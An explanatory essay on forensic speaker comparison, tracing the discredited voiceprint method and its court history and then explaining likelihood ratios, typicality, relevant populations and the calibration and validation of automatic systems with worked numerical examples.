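# Similarity to genuine samples as evidence when a forger aims for similarity

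## How speaker comparison began, and why the voiceprint failed

Forensic speaker comparison is the examination of voice recordings to help a court decide whether the same person speaks on them. It is one way of comparing a disputed item with samples known to be genuine. Other examples are comparing a signature on a will with signatures on old checks, or a text with the usual output of the computer model that supposedly wrote it. Close resemblance is evidence that the item is genuine, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often items from other sources resemble the samples as closely. That frequency can change completely if someone made the item to resemble the samples. There are more than sixty years of experiments and court rulings on accidental resemblance between speakers. Because of computer-made voices, examiners must now deal with deliberate resemblance too.

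### A call and an interview

Suppose a man telephones a school and threatens to burn it down. The school's system records eleven seconds of his speech. Two weeks later, detectives record a forty-minute interview with a suspect, who denies making the call. The call is the questioned recording, whose speaker is in dispute. The interview is the known recording, which comes from an identified person and serves as the reference.

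The two recordings would differ even if the suspect did make the call. The caller was shouting into a telephone, while the man in the interview room is guarded and tired. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, which cuts off much of the hiss in a sound like "s". *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) also lists background noise, echoing rooms, distant microphones and compressed file formats as common problems. Such mismatches can make one person sound like two, or hide real differences between two people. A bank that checks its customers' voices has a much easier job, because the customer wants the system to recognize him, has supplied good samples in advance, and will call back from a quiet room if asked.

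Even perfect equipment would not solve the problem, because people do not repeat themselves exactly. A speaker rarely says a word the same way twice, even in immediate succession, according to *Voice Identification Research*, the Michigan State Police's report of a large study from around 1970. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents how emotion, fatigue, illness, background noise and the person on the other end of the line all alter the voice. Voices also change over the years. The vowels in Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, for example, shifted noticeably between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Differences between speakers come from anatomy and learned habits of speech. A comparison method works only to the extent that these differences exceed the variation within each speaker's own voice, and for some pairs of people they don't.

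### Scores, thresholds and two ways of being wrong

Many methods reduce a pair of recordings to a similarity score, a number that expresses how alike the two samples are. To decide whether the samples come from the same speaker, someone has to choose a threshold and treat every pair that scores above it as a match.

In an invented test, a system scores the similarity of 1,000 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 1,000 pairs from different speakers, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the threshold for a match is 60, perhaps 20 of the same-speaker pairs score below it, a false rejection rate of 2%. Perhaps 100 of the different-speaker pairs reach it, a false acceptance rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 75 might cut the false acceptance rate to 1% but raise the false rejection rate to 12%. At a threshold in between, say 68, both rates are 5%. Engineers call this the equal error rate,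 or EER, and use it to rank systems because it is a single number that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold.

The EER is of limited use to a court. A false acceptance in the school case would tie an innocent man to a crime, while a false rejection would clear a guilty one, and the EER doesn't show how to weigh these errors against each other. It is also the same whether the pair being compared scored 69 or 98. Most importantly, it describes only the 2,000 pairs used to calculate it. Noisier recordings would give a different EER, and so would speakers who all grew up in the same town.

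It would change again if one of the speakers were a forger. A forger is any person or system that produces a sample meant to pass as genuine. A forger who optimizes for similarity uses the comparison itself as a guide, obtaining recordings of the target, making an attempt, checking how close it comes, and keeping the changes that bring it closer. A human mimic does this by ear, and a program that generates speech can do it many thousands of times against a scoring program. In the invented test, the 1,000 different-speaker pairs came from people with no reason to sound like one another, so the 5% measures accidental resemblance. If the threatening caller was a colleague trying to frame the suspect, the 5% would not apply to that caller.

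### A cautious start at Bell Laboratories

Speaker comparison as a laboratory technique goes back to the sound spectrograph, which Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in the 1940s. The machine turns a few seconds of speech into a picture called a spectrogram, with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis, and darker marks where the sound has more energy. During the Second World War, Bell researchers studied whether spectrograms could identify speakers on intercepted enemy radio. Two of them, C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp, completed a classified report, "Voice Print Identification", in 1944. It stayed secret until 1960.

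The report was more cautious than its title. According to Yang and colleagues, Gray and Kopp called their work preliminary and warned that microphones, emotional state, ordinary variation and deliberate disguise could all alter the pattern. They wanted examiners to consider pitch, rhythm, pauses, breathing and articulation together, then check the closest visual match by listening. They also proposed measuring how often particular speech characteristics occur in the relevant population, in the hope of building a probability table, since a feature that many speakers share is weaker evidence of identity than a rare one. Forensic scientists now call this typicality, and they took decades to return to it. The wartime work remained a proposal. The report gave no error rates, and nothing in the released archive shows that anyone tried the procedure in the field.

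### Kersta's voiceprint

In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell Laboratories, brought the word back with a much simpler method. An examiner laid out spectrograms of the same ten common words from the questioned and known recordings and compared them by eye. Listening became optional, and the population frequencies disappeared. A notice from July of that year, *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable*, describes one of the early tests: trained subjects sorted shuffled cards, each bearing one spoken word, into piles by speaker, and got more than 97% of about 25,000 decisions right. Kersta's own article went higher, reporting 99.65% correct identification. His examiners were high school students with a week of training, a detail that OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024) records. (OSAC is a body that drafts standards for forensic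 science in the United States.)

The 99.65% came from closed trials, in which the right speaker is always among the candidates. The examiner only has to find the nearest voice and cannot wrongly accept an outsider. The speakers had also said the words in isolation, and the recordings to be matched dated from the same time. The school case meets none of these conditions, and the caller may be somebody the police have never recorded.

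The reasoning was also flawed. According to the Michigan State Police, Kersta's examiners matched similarities and disregarded dissimilarities, which they assumed were only variation within one speaker. But whether the recordings came from one speaker was the question they were supposed to answer. Disregarding dissimilarities also helps an imitator, who then needs to get only some features of the voice right.

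Other laboratories got much higher error rates. In a 1968 experiment, Stevens and colleagues gave observers reference spectrograms of eight speakers and then 32 test items, of which either four or 16 came from speakers outside that set. The observers mistook many of these outsiders for speakers in the set, considerably more often when they compared spectrograms than when they listened. They had little training, which may explain part of the result. Kersta had also claimed that disguise, including mimicry of another person's voice, had essentially no effect on the method. The Michigan State Police found no experimental data to support this claim and declined to treat it as established.

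### What the Michigan State study measured

The dispute led the US Department of Justice to fund a proper test, which Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University ran from 1968 to 1970. It is still the most informative experiment of the voiceprint period, mainly because it varied the conditions systematically instead of using only favorable ones.

Tosi's group drew 250 speakers at random from about 25,000 male students and recorded them saying nine cue words alone, in a fixed sentence, and in varying sentences. Some comparisons used recordings from one session and others from two. Twenty-nine examiners with about a month of training tried to match an unknown voice to one of 10, 20 or 40 known voices, by eye only. They worked alone or in groups of two or three and spent around 15 minutes on each trial. In closed trials they knew that the right speaker was among the known voices, while in open trials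 he might not be. The experiment produced 34,992 comparisons, though Yang and colleagues give the total as 34,996.

| Conditions | Total error |
|---|---|
| Closed trials, same session, isolated words | 0.51% |
| Open trials, different sessions, fixed sentences | about 14% |
| Open trials, different sessions, varying sentences | about 18% |
| As the row above, counting only trials where the right speaker was present | 29.01% |

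The first row reproduces Kersta's conditions and comes close to his result, so his number was probably an honest measurement. In the middle rows, which the study treats as relevant to casework, the error rate is roughly thirty times as high. Some of that increase comes from missed matches, which cannot occur in closed trials. False identifications alone (the study's name for false acceptances) still raise the error rate about tenfold, to between 4% and 6%.

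Tosi and colleagues were more hopeful than these figures suggest. They pointed out that a professional would have more time, could listen to the recordings, and could decline to answer. Some data supported the last point, since examiners had marked about 60% of their wrong decisions as uncertain. In the version published in 1972, forced decisions gave about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations (false rejections). From the examiners' confidence ratings, without a second experiment, they estimated that a "no opinion" option would have lowered these rates to about 2% and 5%, with a decision in only 74% of comparisons. The option lowers the error rates by removing hard cases from the count, without making examiners any better at telling voices apart.

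A later survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners took this much further, with 0.31% false identifications and 0.53% false eliminations, but the examiners reached a decision in only 34.8% of the comparisons. Another weakness of records from real cases is that they don't include the correct answers. The Michigan police laboratory had by then examined 673 voices, identified 105, eliminated 172 and given no definite opinion on 396. In thirty cases the person identified later confessed or made admissions. Michigan State Police learned of no case in which an identification had proved wrong, but they could not have counted mistakes that nobody discovered.

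The experiment also did not test any speaker who was trying to pass for somebody else. The experimenters listed disguised voices among the topics for later work.

### Divided courts and unconvinced scientists

Courts had begun to hear voiceprint evidence before any of this was available. At the first trial to allow it, the jury could not agree on how much weight it deserved. In California's *People v. King* (1968), Kersta likened the accuracy of his method to that of fingerprints, and seven defense witnesses opposed him. One of them, the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, compared Kersta's tests involving voice mimics to parlor tricks. Kersta conceded that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective, and the appeal court ruled the evidence inadmissible.

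By the early 1970s other courts were admitting voiceprint evidence. The split that followed arose partly because courts applied different legal tests, so two courts could agree about the science and still rule differently. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required general acceptance among scientists and rejected the method in *United States v. Addison* (1974) because it lacked that acceptance. Maine's highest court asked only whether the evidence was relevant and helpful. It admitted the evidence in *State v. Williams* (1978) and treated doubts about examiners and experiments as questions of how much weight to give it.

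Speech scientists were less divided. In 1970 Richard Bolt and five colleagues reviewed the matter for the Acoustical Society of America's committee on speech communication in *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms*. They rejected the fingerprint analogy because one speaker can produce visibly different spectrograms of the same words, and two speakers can produce similar ones. In a follow-up letter, *Speaker identification by speech spectrograms*, Bolt, Cooper and colleagues (1973) took account of the new Michigan State results and repeated that nobody had scientifically established the method's reliability under practical conditions.

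The FBI then asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the method. The Academy's National Research Council appointed a committee of eight, which reported in February 1979. Koenig's *Results of the National Academy of Sciences' Study* summarizes the findings for police readers. The practice assumed that voices vary less within a speaker than between speakers, or vary differently, and the committee found too little theory and data to support this. Existing error rates covered "only a few of the many combinations of conditions encountered in real-life situations". The committee urged "great caution" in forensic use, asked that anyone presenting such evidence explain its limits to the court, and took no position on whether courts should admit it.

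The middle finding applies most widely. The committee based it on the fact that the good results came from clean, matched recordings of cooperative speakers, and that laboratory errors grew as the conditions came closer to real ones, a pattern that OSAC also draws from the 1979 report. The committee had no data showing that voiceprint examiners performed badly in real cases, but the finding did not require any. A 0.51% error rate measured on students reading words aloud in one session can't be applied to an eleven-second threat on a bad line without testing recordings like that.

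### Practice today

The voiceprint lost its standing slowly, and some police agencies kept comparing spectrograms afterward. Morrison and Enzinger describe two surveys. In the first, from 2011, 25 of 35 practitioners combined trained listening with acoustic measurements, seven used automatic software under human supervision, and none mentioned spectrogram matching. In the second, which INTERPOL published in 2016, 44 police agencies reported that they could compare speakers, many of them by several methods. Twenty-five combined listening and measurement, 20 used supervised software, and 21 still compared spectrograms, with or without listening. The surveys covered different groups, so the difference between them does not show that spectrogram matching had revived. Scientific American's *Voice Analysis Should Be Used with Caution in Court* cites INTERPOL's figures as evidence that half of forensic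 experts still use discredited techniques. That proportion is about right for the agencies that answered, but the figures don't show how much those agencies relied on spectrograms in any given case.

A more recent survey, from 2019, found that around 60% of practitioners combined listening and measurement, and that the use of automatic systems had risen considerably since 2011. OSAC cites it in its December 2024 guide, a proposed standard that calls voiceprinting discredited and describes seven methods in current use without preferring any. Examiners differ just as much in how they word a conclusion. In the school case, one laboratory might say outright whether the suspect made the call, though this is rare. Another might call him "very likely" the speaker, and a third might report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if he made the call than if someone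 else did.

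## The likelihood ratio: closeness, rarity and a stated alternative

A laboratory that reports a likelihood ratio, or LR, has to name two competing explanations of the evidence, called propositions. In the school case, one proposition might be that the suspect made the call, and the other that some other man with the same accent made it. The examiner estimates how probable the measured properties of the recording would be if each proposition were true, and divides one probability by the other:

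LR = p(E | same speaker) ÷ p(E | different speaker)

E stands for the evidence, p for probability and the vertical bar for "if". An LR of 100 supports the first proposition, an LR of 1/100 supports the second just as strongly, and an LR of 1 supports neither.

### What the expert answers and what the court decides

The court wants to know who spoke. The expert can only tell it how probable the evidence is under each proposition. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects the two questions. In its odds form it reads:

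prior odds × LR = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds the court assigns, before hearing the voice evidence, that the suspect made the call. The posterior odds are what those odds should become after the court hears it.

Suppose the LR is 86. If almost anyone in town could have made the call, a juror might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the suspect did. The posterior odds are then 86 to 1,000, a probability of about 8%. If telephone records had already brought the odds to 1 to 10, the same LR, from the same recordings and expert work, would raise them to 8.6 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

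"The evidence is 86 times as probable if the suspect spoke" is easily mistaken for "it is 86 times as probable that the suspect spoke". Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. In the first example, it would raise the stated probability that the suspect spoke from 8% to almost 99%. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives experts a standard warning against the fallacy to put in their reports.

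Some experts skip the LR and report a probability, such as 95%, that the suspect is the speaker. To do so, they must have used prior odds, as Morrison and Enzinger point out in their introduction to the field. If they picked the odds arbitrarily, two experts who agree completely about the recordings can report different probabilities. If they took the odds from the rest of the case, the court has already heard that evidence and may count it twice. A flat "identification" amounts to infinite odds, which no alibi could reduce.

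### A difference of one hertz

The weight of closeness as evidence depends on the denominator of the LR, as an example with a single measurement shows. A voice's pitch depends on how many times a second the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (Hz). Suppose that a man's average pitch varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 5 Hz around his long-term average, and that men's long-term averages have a mean of 120 Hz and a standard deviation of 20 Hz. Suppose also that both kinds of variation follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. This example leaves out the effect of shouting, which would have raised the school caller's pitch. The average pitch in a recording of a randomly chosen man varies for both reasons, so its standard deviation is √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6 Hz.

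Suppose a known speaker's voice averages 120 Hz and a questioned recording measures 121 Hz. If he is the speaker on the recording, the chance of a reading within half a hertz of 121 is about 7.8%. If the speaker is another man, the chance is about 1.9%, since 121 Hz is close to the middle of the population. Dividing the first chance by the second gives an LR of about 4. If both voices were 50 Hz higher, they would be just as close to each other, but the LR would be about 86 because few men speak at 171 Hz.

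| Known speaker's average | Questioned recording | Chance of this reading if he spoke | Chance if another man spoke | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 Hz | 121 Hz | 7.8% | 1.9% | 4.0 |
| 170 Hz | 169 Hz | 7.8% | 0.11% | 68 |
| 170 Hz | 170 Hz | 8.0% | 0.10% | 78 |
| 170 Hz | 171 Hz | 7.8% | 0.09% | 86 |

In the last two rows, a perfect match gives a lower LR than a reading 1 Hz away. The extra hertz makes the reading slightly less probable for the known speaker, but it lowers the probability for other men by more. The LR keeps rising until the questioned recording reaches about 173 Hz. For the man at 120 Hz, even a perfect match gives an LR of only 4.1, so an examiner who measured only pitch could not get strong evidence against him, however good the recordings were.

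A similarity score based only on the difference in hertz treats the 120 Hz man and the 170 Hz man alike. Under the same assumptions, and averaged over known speakers of every pitch, a 1 Hz difference is about 5.6 times as probable when the recording comes from the known speaker as when it comes from another man. A system that converted the score into an LR would therefore report 5.6 for both men, which somewhat overstates the evidence against the man at 120 Hz and understates the evidence against the man at 170 Hz by a factor of 15.

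Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, demonstrated the problem by simulation. They invented a population with a known distribution, so that they could calculate the true LR for any comparison. One of their two known speakers was exactly average and the other was less typical. They then estimated LRs from 1,000 simulated sets of data. Scores based on similarity alone gave the same curve of LRs for both speakers, shifted along the scale, and these LRs were generally far from the true values. Scores that also took account of typicality gave LRs much closer to the true values. Converting a similarity-only score into an LR later cannot fix the problem, because the score does not record whether the voices were at 120 Hz or 170 Hz.

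Morrison (2025), in *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, concludes that nobody should use methods that ignore typicality. Vergeer (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, disagrees in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*. Vergeer ranked the common types of LR system by how accurate the court's probabilities would be, on average, after using them. The ranking assumes that each system is well calibrated, meaning that its LRs neither overstate nor understate the strength of the evidence. Every type gave more accurate probabilities than the prior odds alone. The best type needs the most data, which makes it the hardest to build.

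The two positions are compatible. The figure of 5.6 is correct for someone who knows only that the recordings differ by 1 Hz, and using it is better than ignoring the evidence. But an examiner normally knows the pitch itself, and a defendant with an ordinary voice is entitled to have the examiner use it. Vergeer's argument is best read as a defense of using similarity-only systems when nobody can build anything better. The argument has some practical importance because many newer systems use neural networks, and Vergeer notes that it is unknown whether or how these account for rarity. Morrison and Enzinger are more confident that the scores of automatic speaker recognition systems, including those that use neural networks, reflect both similarity and typicality.

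### Who else could have spoken

The examiner has to measure typicality against the relevant population, which is the people who could have produced the questioned recording if the known speaker did not. The examiner usually defines this population by what is obvious from listening to the recording, such as the speaker's sex, language and broad accent, provided that neither side disputes these. The known speaker's own characteristics don't define it, because under the different-speaker proposition someone else produced the recording.

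In the pitch example the other possible speakers were all men. Suppose instead that the recording is too poor to tell whether the caller was a man or a woman, and that the possible callers include an equal number of women, whose pitch averages 200 Hz with the same spread. For the known speaker at 120 Hz, the LR doubles from 4 to about 8, because few women speak at 121 Hz and so the reading is rarer in the larger population. The court's final odds don't change, because doubling the number of possible callers also halves the prior odds. For the known speaker at 170 Hz, the LR falls from 86 to about 19, and the case against the suspect does weaken, because many women could have produced that pitch.

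*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) notes that the relevant population can also be a single person. If the defense says that the suspect's brother made the call, and the brother's average is 168 Hz, a reading of 171 Hz gives an LR of about 1.2. This barely distinguishes the two propositions, although the same measurements gave an LR of 86 against the earlier alternative. Morrison and colleagues therefore want experts to tell the court which propositions and population they adopted. Without that information, nobody can judge whether the LR applies to the question in dispute.

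Choosing the alternative can take considerable work, as in an Australian case that *A New Paradigm for the Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, by Morrison and Enzinger, describes. Someone had telephoned a financial institution's call center, leaving 46 seconds of usable speech, and the police had a recorded interview with a suspect. The caller was clearly an adult man speaking Australian English, and the examiners had a database of 231 such men. But they had received the recordings only because a police officer thought the two voices sounded similar. Australian men in general were therefore too broad a comparison group, since the police would not have submitted a recording of a man who sounded nothing like the caller. The examiners asked listeners similar to the officer to pick out the speakers in the database who sounded enough like the caller. They also altered the database recordings to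 imitate the telephone line, the call center's noise and the interview room. The resulting likelihood ratio was 343, with people speaking in their own voices as the alternative.

### From DNA to an international standard

DNA analysts adopted the LR as their standard in the mid-1990s, and DNA is the simplest case. Suppose a bloodstain and a suspect have the same DNA profile, and one person in a million has it. If the blood is the suspect's, a match is certain, leaving aside laboratory errors. If it came from an unrelated person, the probability of a match is one in a million. The LR is therefore a million, entirely because the profile is rare. Voices are harder because each speaker's voice varies, so the numerator is never 1 and the examiner has to model variation within speakers as well as between them.

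Researchers had nevertheless begun to calculate LRs from voice measurements in the 1990s, and more did so from about 2000, according to *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020). In 2009 an association of forensic providers in the United Kingdom and Ireland issued standards that require the LR framework. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommended the framework across forensic science and included it in its guidelines on automatic speaker recognition.

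Many practitioners were slower to change. In the 2011 survey of 35 voice examiners, only seven used LRs, in numbers or in words, while 14 reported the probability that the suspect was the speaker. Another 11 used a British scheme from 2007, in which examiners first judged whether two recordings were "consistent" with one speaker and then rated how distinctive the voice was on a five-step scale. The scheme accounted for typicality but put the two judgments on different scales, so nobody could combine them into a single weight. Its lead authors abandoned it in 2015 in favor of LRs. Of the 44 police agencies in INTERPOL's survey, 18 used LRs of some kind, and 22 still reported identification, exclusion or an inconclusive result.

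The most recent step is ISO 21043, an international standard covering all of forensic science. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) lists its five parts as vocabulary; the recovery, transport and storage of items; analysis; interpretation; and reporting. ISO published the part on interpretation, *Forensic sciences* (2025), in June 2025. Under its section 6.2, examiners "shall assess the ratio of the probabilities of the observations" if each of two propositions were true. This ratio is the LR, though the standard lets examiners express the result in words as well as in numbers.

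Section 6.3 also permits categorical opinions, provided the examiner judges it "impossible" to obtain the observations under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, object that this readmits the certainty that LRs were meant to replace. A categorical opinion is an LR with zero in the denominator, and it's hard to see what could justify the zero. A firearms examiner who attributes a bullet to one gun has compared only a handful of others and ruled out all the rest without examining them. The standard's own example of a categorical opinion is an exclusion, which is much easier to defend, but its wording does not limit such opinions to exclusions. The objection is particularly strong in speaker comparison, where the examiner would have to rule out every other speaker and every explanation that nobody in the case had thought of, including imitation.

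### Whose number is it?

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have a more basic objection. Bayes' theorem describes how one person's beliefs should fit together. A juror who multiplies his own prior odds by an expert's LR is combining two people's judgments, which the theorem doesn't require. The expert chose a population, a set of measurements and a statistical model, and the juror might have chosen differently. *The Influence of Validation Data* (2024) concludes that recipients must interpret expert opinions for themselves, and notes that forensic scholars have written little about how to do this.

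Morrison and Enzinger's introduction shows how much such choices matter. They calculated the LR for a questioned recording at 99 Hz from one simulated set of pitch data. Sorting the data into bands 10 Hz wide gave 5.45, bands of 5 Hz gave 3.57, bands of 1 Hz gave 3.00, and a smooth normal curve gave 3.12, all with correct arithmetic. In the call center case, the examiners put a range of 25 to 4,599 around their estimate of 343.

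Defenders of the LR accept part of this. Morrison and colleagues use the multiplication to explain what an LR means and say they are not instructing courts how to reason. They also want experts to disclose their data and choices, so that a court can reject them. The objection applies at least as strongly to an expert who calls the suspect "very likely" the speaker, since that opinion also depends on choices, and they are harder to see. Lund and Iyer are right about the logic, but their argument gives no reason to prefer the older kinds of conclusion. It does mean that a juror who hears "343" also needs to know how the expert calculated it and how well LRs from the same method have performed when the true answer was known.

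Forensic scientists also disagree about whether to state a number at all. ENFSI's guideline includes a scale of phrases such as "much more probable", each tied to a range of LRs. Morrison and Enzinger criticize such phrases because people interpret them differently. The case for words is that many examiners lack the data for a trustworthy number. A phonetician knows from experience that a pitch of 120 Hz is common among men and 70 Hz is rare, and can give more weight to a match at 70 Hz without calculating anything. Assigning that judgment an LR of 86 would suggest precision it doesn't have.

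The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance of January 2026 bases how experts report the weight of evidence on the data they have. Experts with enough good data should report a number. Those with limited data should give an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", along with a verbal equivalent. Those who have only their own experience should describe the weight in words and say that other experts might differ. The guidance also rules out converting a phrase back into a number. This prevents false precision, but a juror who hears only the phrase has no number to multiply the prior odds by.

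American bodies have been more reluctant to settle on one framework. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, preferred statements with a statistical foundation but declined to recommend one model for all purposes, saying LRs "may be useful for some purposes, but not others". OSAC prefers none of the methods described in its guide to speaker recognition, and it neither recommends nor discourages particular procedures in its guidance on reporting DNA results. For Y-chromosome DNA, that guidance covers both LRs and simple counts of how often a profile occurs in a database.

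Staying neutral between those two does little harm, because a figure for a profile's rarity supplies the denominator of an LR. Neutrality is harder to justify between an LR and a bare "identification", which leaves out the alternative. OSAC is not always neutral on that choice, since its draft *Best Practice Recommendations for Evaluative Forensic DNA Testimony* calls for experts to consider at least two propositions so that they don't evaluate the evidence from one side only. How experts should communicate their findings more generally remains an open question in the United States. NIST (2025) has published the proceedings of a workshop on LRs, verbal scales and OSAC's own scales of conclusions as material for a review of that question.

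## Calibration and validation under the conditions of the case

A laboratory can check whether an LR of 343 can be taken at face value by running the same method on many pairs of recordings whose speakers it already knows. LRs of about 343 should be 343 times as common among the same-speaker pairs as among the different-speaker pairs. A system is well calibrated if its LRs pass this check across their whole range. Some systems that are very good at telling speakers apart fail it badly.

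### Good ranking, false weights

Suppose a system reports an LR of 1,000 if two recordings seem to match and 1/1,000 if they don't. In a test, it reports 1,000 for 90% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs. That answer is nine times as common among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs, so its true LR is 9.

A juror who starts with odds of 1 to 100 and accepts the stated figure ends up with odds of 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. With the correct figure, the juror ends up with odds of 9 to 100, or about 8%.

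The equal error rate (EER) does not detect this, because it depends only on how the pairs rank by score. Relabeling the two answers as 9 and 1/9, or as a million and a millionth, does not change the ranking, so the EER stays at 10%.

### From raw score to likelihood ratio

Automatic systems usually begin with a raw score. In their handbook chapter on statistical models, Morrison and colleagues describe a good raw score as an uncalibrated LR. It reflects both similarity and typicality, but it comes from a model that estimates a great many parameters from too little data and makes assumptions that real speech violates. A higher score means stronger support for the same-speaker proposition, but the number has no meaning on its own, and even a positive score may be evidence for different speakers.

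Calibration converts the score into a usable LR. The examiner collects many pairs of recordings from the relevant population and in the conditions of the case, each known to come from the same speaker or from different speakers. The system scores every pair, giving one set of same-speaker scores and one set of different-speaker scores. In the chapter's example, the same-speaker scores average +0.5, the different-speaker scores average −1.5, and each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two recordings in the case score +0.5, the same-speaker curve has a height of 0.399 at that score and the different-speaker curve has a height of 0.054, so the LR is 0.399 ÷ 0.054, or 7.39.

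If both curves have the same spread, the whole calculation reduces to a straight line:

ln(LR) = a + b × score

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is 1 and b is 2. A score of +0.5 gives 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the LR is e², or 7.39, as before. A score of −0.5, halfway between the two averages, gives an LR of exactly 1. A score of −0.2 gives an LR of about 1.8, which slightly favors the same-speaker proposition, even though the negative score looks like evidence against the suspect.

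Real scores seldom follow bell curves, so most practitioners find a and b by logistic regression, which works better for such scores. Any choice of a and b turns each training score into an LR and, with even prior odds, into a probability that the speakers are the same. The program adjusts a and b until these probabilities fit the known answers as closely as possible, penalizing confident mistakes heavily. Because the line slopes upward, pairs with higher scores still get higher LRs.

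The line can mislead if the pairs used to fit it were recorded under different conditions from those in the case. If something about the case recordings raised every score by 1, whoever was speaking, the system would separate speakers as well as before, but the line would give LRs about 7.4 times too high. Klug, Jessen and colleagues found a similar shift in German police recordings, which they report in *Collection and analysis of multi-condition audio recordings for forensic automatic speaker recognition*. Pairs of voice messages got higher raw scores than pairs of intercepted telephone calls, by about the same amount for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. An examiner who used telephone calls to calibrate scores from voice messages would therefore have overstated the evidence against suspects.

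Suitable training pairs are hard to get for texts as well as voices. Obtaining and preparing such data is one of the main difficulties of calibration for experts who compare disputed texts with an author's known writing, according to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026).

### What a misleading answer costs

To measure calibration as well as ranking, a test has to penalize each answer according to its size. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which Brümmer and du Preez proposed in 2006:

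Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

The logarithms are to base 2, so the penalties are in bits. The two kinds of pair count equally, however many there are of each.

| Stated LR | Penalty if the speakers are the same | Penalty if they are different |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 9.97 | 0.001 |
| 1/9 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
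| 9 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.97 |

A system that always outputs an LR of 1 receives a penalty of log₂(2), or 1 bit, on every pair, so its Cllr is 1. The penalty for an LR of 1,000 is log₂(1,001), or almost 10 bits, if the pair comes from different speakers, and almost 0 if it comes from the same speaker.

The two-answer system, which reports likelihood ratios of 1,000 and 1/1,000, is right on 90% of pairs. Its penalty is 0.001 bits on each of those pairs and 9.97 bits on each of the rest, which gives an average, the Cllr, of 1.00. An uninformative system that always reported a likelihood ratio of 1 would score the same. If the two answers were changed to 9 and 1/9, the Cllr would fall to 0.47. If they were changed to a million and one in a million, it would rise to about 2.

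Klug and colleagues found the same pattern in real casework material. They used 62 voice messages from 20 German men, which gave 42 same-speaker and 798 different-speaker comparisons. The raw scores had an EER of 4.3%, which is good, and a Cllr of 2.37, which is much worse than saying nothing. After calibration the EER was 4.4% and the Cllr 0.18. (The EER moved slightly because the program left the speakers in each comparison out of the calibration data, so the line differed a little from pair to pair.)

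Comparing voice messages with telephone calls was harder. The raw scores had an EER of 16.3% and a Cllr of 14.73, and calibration reduced the Cllr only to 0.84. But this test had just seven speakers, fewer than half the minimum that the software's manual recommends for calibration. One of the seven was a man whose recordings did not resemble each other or anyone else's. Without him, the calibrated Cllr fell to 0.43. Klug and colleagues suggest screening for such speakers, but a suspect could be one of them, and the improved figures would not apply to him.

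A system can have a Cllr below 1 and still be poorly calibrated. In the voice-message test, the researchers also adjusted the raw scores by comparing each recording with those of unrelated speakers. This alone reduced the Cllr to 0.62, which looks acceptable. Calibration then reduced it to 0.12, so most of the 0.62 came from wrong weights.

### Reading a Tippett plot

Cllr summarises a whole test in one number, while a Tippett plot shows every LR in the test. Its horizontal axis is the base-10 logarithm of the LR, so 0 is neutral, +3 means an LR of 1,000 and −3 means an LR of 1/1,000. One curve rises to the right, and its height at any point is the share of same-speaker pairs with that LR or a lower one. The other rises to the left and gives the share of different-speaker pairs with that LR or a higher one. To the right of 0, the different-speaker curve shows how often the system wrongly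 supported the same-speaker proposition, and how strongly.

The height at which the curves cross is the EER. In a good system the curves cross low, slope gently and lie far apart. If they cross well to the right of 0, all the LRs are too high, and if to the left, too low. The 2021 Consensus statement by Morrison and colleagues illustrates this with invented data. Before calibration, both curves lie too far to the right and the Cllr is 1.068. After calibration, they cross near 0 and the Cllr is 0.698.

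LRs can also lie too far from 1 in both directions, or too close to it. Those of the two-answer system are too far from 1, even though its plot would be perfectly centered. A rule of probability helps to detect such exaggeration. In a well-calibrated system, at most one in 1,000 different-speaker pairs can have an LR of 1,000 or more, because such results are at least 1,000 times as common among same-speaker pairs, where their share can't exceed 100%. The two-answer system's different-speaker curve is at 10% for an LR of 1,000, which is 100 times this limit.

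The plot also provides a check on the LR calculated in the case. If the LRs in the test ranged from 1/1,000 to 100 and the LR in the case was 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, such as test recordings that don't represent the questioned speaker's population.

### The 2021 Consensus

In 2019 there was still no agreement on when a system is good enough for court. In September of that year, twelve specialists met, mostly at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, to try to reach one. After many rounds of comments, Morrison and colleagues published the result in 2021 as *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, with 13 authors and seven further supporters. It covers systems that calculate numerical LRs from measurements, data and statistical models.

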